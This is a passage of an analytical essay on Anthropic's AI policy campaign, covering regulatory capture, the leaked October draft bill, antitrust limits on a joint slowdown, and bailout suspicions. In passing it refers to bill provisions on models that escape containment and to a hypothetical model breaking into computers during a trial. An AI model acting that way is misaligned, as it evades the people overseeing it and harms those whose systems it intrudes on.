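Erickson tries to document such a friendship. He writes that the experts advising a new AI agency would come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's own investors, and names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as donors to the AI safety movement. At the end he discloses that he asked Anthropic's Claude to assemble the case and made only a few edits to what it wrote. The column gets at least one detail wrong, saying that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz was one of several other investors. Still, both men invested in Anthropic and have given large sums to AI safety groups, so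 the overlap that worries Erickson exists. He gives no example of an evaluator treating Anthropic more kindly than a competitor.

Dave Karpf, writing from the left, has a better argument because it doesn't require a conspiracy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing ads for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. An evaluator who sits in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and might not want to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people who are also deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

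Governments have partial remedies for this problem. They could charge every lab a fee and use the money to pay evaluators properly, so that no lab paid its own inspector. They could also limit moves between evaluating labs and working for them. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. These measures would not stop evaluators from thinking like the lab staff they sit next to, but they would remove the most obvious reasons to go easy on the labs.

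### Regulation, but not on the companies' terms

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's view, each part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and Amodei would revise any part that hindered the company. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

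As with the coal miners' wages, a law requiring safety tests would cost Anthropic almost nothing if it already pays for them, while competitors that don't test would have to start. Anthropic more or less acknowledged this when it endorsed SB 53, saying that the law would formalize practices that it "and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the companies that had to catch up would mostly be large, because the law exempts small ones. It might help Anthropic compete with large, careless competitors, but it wouldn't shut out startups. Any decent safety law will also cost careful companies less than careless ones, so it is hard to see how else a government could raise standards.

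Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive. Both agree with Sacks that the companies should not design their own regulation. Sacks concludes that there should be less regulation, while Karpf and Noah want the government to write the rules without following the companies' lead.

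### Open-weight models

The accusation is most serious for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. A law requiring developers to keep that control for as long as people used a model would prohibit open release, even if it never mentioned open weights.

Some of Amodei's critics think the purpose of his campaign is to shut out smaller rivals. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes many angry replies to a long post he wrote in December about his work on legislation. Some commenters linked the post to Nvidia and Jensen Huang, and said Amodei's real motive was to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business. Erickson names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy its open models nor outspend it. He says those models are about four months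 behind the best closed ones, and will catch up on their own unless the government prevents it.

Meta is a useful example because compliance costs couldn't shut it out. Erickson puts its profit last year at over $60 billion, and $100 million is less than 0.2% of that. Only a rule about how companies release models could do Meta much damage.

Anthropic has not proposed banning open weights, but one of its later concessions could hurt open-weight developers. After the October leak, Cimino told safety advocates who thought the draft took too much power from the states that the company wanted to make it clearer that states could regulate "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". A closed lab could meet such a duty by building a good off switch, but an open-weight developer has no way to shut down copies other people have downloaded. States could avoid the problem by applying the duty only to copies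 a company runs itself, or only to models too dangerous for anyone to download.

How safety rules affect smaller rivals depends largely on which models lawmakers cover. If a rule covers only the most capable models at a given time, an open model that stays four months behind may never fall under it, so open-weight developers have good reason to prefer this kind of rule. If the rule covers every model above a fixed level of ability, the open model reaches that level four months after the leaders do. A fixed level makes more sense for safety, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better model appears.

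A rule that treats open and closed models differently isn't necessarily a pretext for shutting out smaller rivals. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and that is a large part of the danger if the model can do serious harm. Applied to ordinary models, the same restriction would do little for safety but would greatly benefit companies that sell closed models. The people who signed July's open-weights statement and the people who fear superintelligence could agree on this and still disagree about which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

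### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. The draft is valuable evidence because a company that talks about safety in public might ask for something more selfish in private. Many readers did think the draft looked selfish, but not in the way Sacks's theory predicts.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so government lawyers would have had to persuade a judge that far worse harm was imminent.

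Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

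The draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, includes standards for evaluators.

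The two bills were mostly alike on state law. Both would override laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and leave child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model. Nat Purser of the auditing nonprofit AVERI said a bill that overrides many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

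Hashim liked some parts, including the provisions on companies' security and the ways of dealing with models that escape containment. But he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

The draft fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants to shut out smaller rivals. Any startup could afford a cheap audit from a self-certified evaluator. A high bar for blocking models protects Meta and Mistral as much as Anthropic. Replacing many state standards with one federal standard might even help small companies more than large ones, because small companies can't afford lawyers for fifty states. Sacks says that Anthropic wants rules heavy enough to crush its competitors, while the safety advocates say that it wanted rules too light to restrain anybody. They can't both be right about the same draft, and its text fits the advocates' description better.

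Capture in Stigler's broader sense fits better. An industry can benefit from a weak law that blocks a stronger one, and a bill that overrode state rules while leaving the Commerce Department almost powerless could have done that. Anthropic also had a more specific motive, because in June the administration had used export controls to take the company's best models off the market. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that when the company published the framework behind the draft, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, wrote that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. A company with that fear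 would want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it.

### Anthropic's replies

An Anthropic spokesperson first said the draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Gold reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that the company was soon on the defensive.

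Cimino then answered the main criticisms, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statements. He said the thresholds came directly from California law and it was probably time to revisit them. He promised to rewrite the language on state law. He wanted courts to be able to halt a model quickly in an emergency, much as they can act when a workplace is dangerous, but he thought this power was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He also pointed out that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place.

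Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power, but he rejects the comparison with workplaces because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing its case, with a quick route to court for the company. He adds that even workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. His version seems better suited to the emergencies Anthropic has been warning about, because a model that is breaking into computers could continue during a trial, and a company that wrongly loses a product for two weeks can usually recover.

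According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes, which were packaging the text to look like a complete bill and writing the part on state law too broadly. He also said he had never read it, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. His not having read it makes a carefully orchestrated plot less likely, but it is otherwise a weak defense, since congressional staff had no way of knowing that he hadn't read what the company sent them.

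His November principles had already moved away from the draft on several points, including licensed evaluators and more freedom for the states. These changes address the safety advocates' concerns, but they also bring Anthropic closer to what Sacks dislikes, because strict audits by licensed evaluators cost more than lenient ones. Exemptions for small developers therefore matter more as the rules get stronger.

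### Where the other large companies stood

The established companies mostly opposed safety rules, which they should have welcomed if the rules protected them as a group. In his December post, Amodei recalled that all the big companies had hated SB 1047 far more than they hate legislation in general. He had judged that the bill was almost certain to fail unless at least one of them was neutral. He wrote that Anthropic has since funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation, and has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in states including Florida, Tennessee and Utah.

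A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. Google could pay for three audits a year more easily than almost any other business, so it should have welcomed the proposal if audits were a good way to keep out competitors. Anthropic may still hope for an advantage over Google and OpenAI, but that would be competition among large companies, since the rule would apply only to big developers.

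The evidence therefore supports a narrower suspicion than Sacks's. Anthropic has asked for rules that suit it, and in October it put protecting itself from the government ahead of stronger safety powers. There is little sign that it has tried to keep startups out. Among smaller rivals, open-weight developers have the most reason to read the next draft closely.

Amodei also revealed in his post that he had written several possible structures for SB 1047 and most of the letter proposing amendments, and had telephoned the governor. One critic, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company should be drafting American laws. The question is fair even if the laws are good. Legislators often lack the technical knowledge to write such rules alone, and Stigler would have expected the companies with the most at stake to offer help first. Publishing every draft would let others check the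 work. Amodei said he would probably do that for a real bill, but outsiders could criticize the October text only because somebody leaked it.

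## The claim that a joint slowdown would be a cartel

In a cartel, competitors agree to compete less, usually to protect their prices or profits. In his September plan, Amodei asks frontier labs to agree on limits to how fast they improve their products. In most industries that would be illegal, whatever the companies' motives, because US courts have repeatedly refused to accept public safety as an excuse for an agreement not to compete.

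### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se (automatically), whatever the justification. Price fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output are another, because scarcity also raises prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models.

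Competitors can break the law by agreeing to slow technical progress, even if they never discuss prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which made the air dirtier, slower AI development might make people safer, but US law gives that important moral difference little weight.

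The main precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks judges would be just as unwilling to accept the argument that competition in the AI industry is too dangerous.

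The companies would have some arguments in their defense. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a limit on output, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. It still struck down the limit. AI companies could say that customers won't trust their products without some joint safety rules. Felstead also accepts that a court might be more lenient when the risk is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies.

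The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is defensible, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement among the companies is the most likely to work but carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating that make a pause credible would also give a prosecutor strong evidence.

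Even a company that expected to win in court might avoid a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has promised not to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this risk could deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less worried, and thinks the companies already have more room to work together on safety than people assume.

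### Two companies that would both like to slow down

A simple example shows why wanting to coordinate is a sign of neither greed, as critics often claim, nor concern, as the companies tend to suggest.

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth $20 billion a year, and each can either slow down or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it has better models and takes most of the customers.

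In one version of the example, racing causes accidents, which hurt both companies because customers stop trusting AI in general. Each company expects to lose $2 billion a year if neither races, $4 billion if one does and $6 billion if both do. A company that races alone takes $15 billion of the market. In the other version, racing is perfectly safe but expensive. A company spends $6 billion a year if it races and $2 billion if it slows down. A company that races alone takes $17 billion of the market.

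| What the companies do | A's income minus accident losses ($ billion) | A's income minus spending ($ billion) | A's profit in both versions ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 − 2 | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| A races, B slows down | 15 − 4 | 17 − 6 | 11 |
| A slows down, B races | 5 − 4 | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 10 − 6 | 10 − 6 | 4 |

If B slows down, A makes $11 billion by racing and $8 billion by slowing down too. If B races, A makes $4 billion by racing and $1 billion by slowing down. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each makes $4 billion instead of the $8 billion it would have made if both had slowed down. Both would gladly sign a binding agreement to slow down, and each would want someone to check that the other kept to it.

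This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios used to describe the labs, and the profits are the same in both versions. Someone who knew only that the companies wanted a joint slowdown with outside checks could not tell whether they feared accidents or wanted to save money, and real companies could easily have both motives.

If the companies slow down to avoid accidents, the public is safer, but if they slow down to save money, customers miss out on whatever improvements the extra $8 billion a year would have bought.

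The example also assumes that accidents are fairly small. Suppose instead that one racing company is enough to risk a disaster, which costs each company $10 billion in expected losses. Racing alone now brings in $5 billion, less than the $8 billion from slowing down together, so neither company wants to cheat if it is sure the other has slowed down. But if B races anyway, A makes nothing by racing and loses $5 billion by slowing down, so A would refuse to stop alone even if it was sincerely afraid. This is a reasonable answer to Steven Sinofsky's complaint that the labs "could just stop", at least if a company's own restraint does little to reduce the danger.

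### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

An agreement's restrictions are a good clue to its purpose. Companies that want to prevent accidents only need to limit the activities that cause them, such as training a model that has failed a safety test or using it to build its successor. They have no safety reason to fix prices or divide up customers, so a rule about either would be close to proof of a cartel. Limits on releases are more ambiguous, because they can keep a dangerous model away from criminals but also give customers less choice. Limits on training are ambiguous too, because they both reduce the danger and save the companies money.

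The companies could remove much of that ambiguity by promising to spend whatever they save on safety research. In the spending version of the example, each would have to spend the $4 billion it saved, leaving it with the same $4 billion profit as if both had raced. A company that only wanted to save money would therefore have no reason to join. In the accident version, there are no savings to spend, and both companies keep their $8 billion. Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment research, but none of his three steps or five principles would set aside money for it.

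Outside verification offers limited reassurance, because cartels need it too. In the 1990s a Zurich consultancy, AC-Treuhand, helped European chemical companies run a price-fixing cartel, partly by tracking whether they stuck to their agreed market shares. It matters most whom the inspector reports to, because reporting to a government or the public lets other people judge whether a delay had a safety reason. It also matters what the companies learn about each other. An evaluator can confirm that two labs are following a rule without telling either when the other plans to release its next model. Amodei's embedded evaluators could work this way, although he has also asked for direct conversations between the labs, which are harder to defend.

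A new company that races could ruin either a cartel or a safety agreement, so both have to deal with newcomers. A genuine safety agreement lets a newcomer build and sell whatever it likes if it meets the same conditions as everyone else, while the companies in a cartel try to keep newcomers out or keep them small. They can use a safety standard to do this. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them.

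Amodei's November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a startup could get close before the rules applied to it. But whether the law would protect the leader depends largely on how it limits the pace of progress. If every company could improve its models by only a certain amount each year, nobody could overtake the leader, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If no company could pass a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, the others could catch up. Parekh describes Amodei's plan as using capability thresholds, which sounds more like the second rule, and that rule is much harder to mistake for a cartel.

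Prices would also be evidence of whether a slowdown was a cartel. Companies could still compete to sell their existing models during a slowdown. If they all raised prices soon after agreeing to slow down, and their costs had not risen, customers would have good reason to suspect a cartel. Stable prices would be weaker evidence that there was no cartel, because customers also lose out if they keep paying the same price for a product that improves more slowly.

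### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They say that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

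*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs trace the beginnings of the coordination to the employees' letter in July. They say the companies did most of the coordinating in public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favorably.

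They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of extinction. He said AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement. A 1939 case helps them, in which the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired after a theater manager sent them all the same letter proposing restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors knew that their rivals had received the same proposal, and they went along with it. Amodei's essay was also a proposal that every rival could see. But the distributors imposed the restrictions, whereas a post saying "Dario is right" does not commit Musk to anything.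 Since 2007 the Court has also required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough.

The July letter is even weaker evidence of a cartel. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios, but the letter asked the US government to act, and competitors can legally lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1965, in the coal mining case that also inspired economists' work on raising rivals' costs.

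The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Subscribers lose nothing from a promise to slow down until a company holds back an improvement because of it, and Anthropic could say that it chose its November delays independently. The lawsuit therefore looks weak as a case about what happened in September. It would be much stronger if the companies signed the kind of agreement Amodei describes in his second step.

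The case still appears to be at an early stage. When Huamani reported on it the day after the filing, the companies had not responded publicly, and no judge had decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them. To enable the talks, officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but they would not have to take part.

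Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or a new law to begin. Both positions can be right, because OpenAI can let evaluators into its own offices without anyone's permission, as Altman had just promised to do, but would need antitrust protection before promising Anthropic that it would delay a model.

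But Amodei's wording doesn't quite fit his plan. A waiver for conversations would let the labs discuss a dangerous capability, but it isn't clear that it would let them agree to limit how fast they progress. Either he wanted an exemption that covered more than conversations, or he expected the government to set the limits.

Officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory safety tests, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption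 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators for what it called a "broad" exemption.

Ferguson makes a good point about the combination. A cartel's higher profits normally attract new competitors, who undercut it. If regulation kept them out and an exemption prevented lawsuits, the cartel could last. The argument is much weaker if the regulation does not apply to small companies, as is the case with the laws Anthropic has supported.

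Left-wing opponents of monopoly also criticized the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", though they too want safety talks and suggest how to structure them.

Before Amodei's essay, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, and at one stage had secured it, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

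### Waiver, guidance or mandate

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. It gives no numbers, so it is better evidence of the experts' reasons than of how many held each view.

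Several distrusted exemptions because of how industries have used them. One pointed to a long history of companies setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw guidance that no longer works. A third thought safety required regulation in advance, because the big developers had already proved they had the wrong incentives.

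One expert who favored guidance also objected to the idea that ordinary antitrust law can handle the problem. If officials may excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer, they might next excuse it for any other popular social or economic goal. The engineers' case arguably forbids that kind of balancing anyway. This is a strong objection to letting the companies' lawyers rely on the rule of reason, but it doesn't apply to a safety law, because Congress can decide that something matters more than competition.

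| | Waiver | Official guidance | Government mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Congress exempts certain kinds of cooperation from antitrust law | Agencies say which kinds of cooperation they do not intend to challenge | A law orders each company to test, wait or stop |
| Who decides how much to slow down | The companies, within the terms of the waiver | The companies, at their own legal risk | The government |
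| Protection from private lawsuits | Yes, for what the waiver covers | No, though it may influence a judge | Yes, for what the law requires |
| Effect on a company that refuses to take part | None | None | It must comply |
| Main weakness | Companies could use it as cover for collusion | Too weak to support a binding pause | Congress has to pass it |

Guidance is the quickest of the three. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, and it answers in a business review letter. The department and the FTC are also rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead says that several people have asked the agencies to cover AI safety. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing or for warning other labs about an incident,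 but it would not be enough for a binding pause, because subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

Antitrust guidance has led to a narrow exemption before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing. But agreeing to delay a product plainly reduces competition, while sharing a warning about hackers hardly does, so it would be much harder to write an exemption that allowed the delay and still prevented abuse.

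A mandate avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would bind Meta and other companies that never wanted to slow down, which no waiver could do. Amodei's November principles rely on a law to set the speed limit and pace the whole industry, so they are less vulnerable to the cartel accusation than his September plan.

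A mandate can still serve the same purpose as a cartel. In the 1940s, a California program made raisin growers hand most of their crop to a committee to keep prices up. Shoppers paid more for raisins, as they would have if the growers had arranged this among themselves. Such an arrangement would have been unlawful, but the Supreme Court allowed the program in 1943 because the state had ordered it.

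## The claim that the slowdown is a bailout

Some critics suspect that the AI companies want a slowdown because they have promised to spend far more than they can earn and need rescuing. People on the right and the left call this a bailout, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some think the companies want public money. Others think they want relief from a spending race that no company can quit on its own, or an excuse for disappointing their investors.

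### From "backstop" to "bailout"

The argument about public money goes back to November 2025, ten months before Amodei called for a slowdown. At a Wall Street Journal conference, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and the federal government to help finance its chips. According to the online essay *The AI Bubble*, she said a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" could make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI take on more debt.

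A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private financing fails. It is valuable to the borrower even if the government never has to pay. Suppose lenders would charge a company 9% a year on a $10 billion loan, but only 5% if the government guaranteed it. The company would save $400 million a year in interest, and taxpayers would take on the risk that the company couldn't repay.

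Within a day, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace one that failed. By September 2026 he was calling the frontier a duopoly, which weakens that argument.

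*The AI Bubble* argues that nobody issues three denials in 24 hours unless the thing they are denying is the plan. But people also rush to deny false claims. Stronger evidence comes from a letter OpenAI sent the White House nine days before Friar spoke, which asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The letter shows that OpenAI did want federal financial help in 2025, but so that the industry could build more.

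It isn't clear who first called this a bailout. Sacks used the word in his denial, and the same month a headline in Naked Capitalism's *Call Your Congresscritters* (2025) accused OpenAI of preparing for a "massive federal bailout". On the right, an undated Blaze Media column predicted that the federal government would be OpenAI's "buyer of last resort".

In the summer of 2026, the people warning about a bailout were mostly worried about a financial bubble. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, urged Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry if it collapsed. On September 2, Polychroniou (2026), in *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook*, interviewed the economist Gerald Epstein about the same danger. Amodei had not yet published his plan, so neither article could have been a response to it.

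After Coxon resigned, several writers connected AI companies' finances with their warnings. According to the summary of *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, a column by the conservative blogger David Strom (2026), AI companies are spreading panic to "seek regulation, limit competition, and secure financial bailouts". But the column itself begins with a different complaint, that Anthropic and OpenAI want to cripple open-source rivals and become monopolies.

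*Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) makes a similar complaint from the left and also warns of soaring costs, but neither its headline nor its summary mentions a bailout. *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model* (Willies, 2026) comes closer to the bailout claim, noting that the companies asked for government intervention just as their financial and legal problems were getting worse.

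In *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, Howell (2026) explicitly compares the AI industry to the banks that were rescued after saying in 2008 that they were too big to fail. He thinks the industry is "now playing the same card". He finds it strange that companies preparing to sell shares would frighten people about their own products, and takes this as a sign of desperation. He warns that the public "may end up paying the bill".

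### What the companies earn and owe

Howell's description fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. On October 26, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company has to file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from leaks and press reports, so they are less certain.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
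| Operating result | $1.6 billion profit in the first half of 2026, leaving out stock-based pay and some other items | $20.9 billion loss in 2025 |
| Cash | $122 billion in cash and short-term investments | Raised $122 billion in 2026, but expects to use up $278 billion by 2030 |
| Computing commitments | $630 billion to about $800 billion, depending on what one counts | About $1.4 trillion in late 2025 |

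Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains why Anthropic can report both this profit and an official loss of $80 billion for the same six months. It had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the business. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

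Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Howell cites a Financial Times report on a leaked company presentation, which said OpenAI would run out of cash in 2028.

Anthropic has a different weakness, which is that it must pay for most of its computing even if its customers leave. Tully reports that 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, point out that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future work.

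Amodei had described this danger in February. A lab has to order computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. If its growth forecast is off by only a year, he said, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

The companies that build the data centers and their lenders are also at risk. *After the AI Crash* (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026. Separate companies do some of the borrowing. They use the money to buy chips, lease the chips to a lab and repay their lenders from the rent. Howell says Anthropic has raised $71 billion this way, and he compares the arrangement to the subprime mortgages that set off the 2008 crash. If a lab stopped paying rent, the lenders could take the chips, but chips lose value much faster than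 houses.

Some of the money also circulates among the same few companies. Nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were payments to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. According to an article on the site of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, the rating agency Fitch named an AI market correction as one of the major short-term risks to financial markets in the third quarter of 2026.

Some AI shares were already falling that summer. In an August essay on his site, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (no relation to the senator) pointed out that Nvidia's shares were slumping and that SpaceX's had dropped sharply within weeks of going on sale.

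New warnings about a bailout followed in November. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project described financial markets as close to buckling and asked Democrats to rule out public funds "under any circumstance". From the right, Horowitz warned in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) that taxpayers might have to back a bailout in 2027.

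These are good reasons to worry that the government will someday rescue an AI company, but they don't show that the companies asked for a slowdown in order to be rescued. Some AI shares were falling before Amodei published his September essay, but Anthropic's revenue had recently more than doubled in a single quarter.

### Do they want public money?

A plan to get public money through extinction warnings would work roughly like this. An AI company signs contracts it can't afford. It persuades officials that its technology is too powerful to leave to the market, and they become closely involved in the business through licenses, inspectors or shares. When lenders refuse to lend it more money, the government decides it can't let the company collapse and uses taxpayers' money to rescue it.

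The last step is more plausible than it sounds. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors can usually force it to sell its assets, and a frontier lab's most valuable assets include its model weights. A government that thought a model could help someone make a pathogen would not want the weights sold to the highest bidder. So warnings about extinction could make officials less willing to let a lab fail. But officials could restrict who can buy the weights without giving the shareholders anything.

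The companies' slowdown proposals published between June and November contain no provision for public money, such as a loan guarantee or a promise to buy computing power. They probably would if the companies were planning to seek a bailout. Amodei's January essay even suggested a tax that might fall on AI companies' profits.

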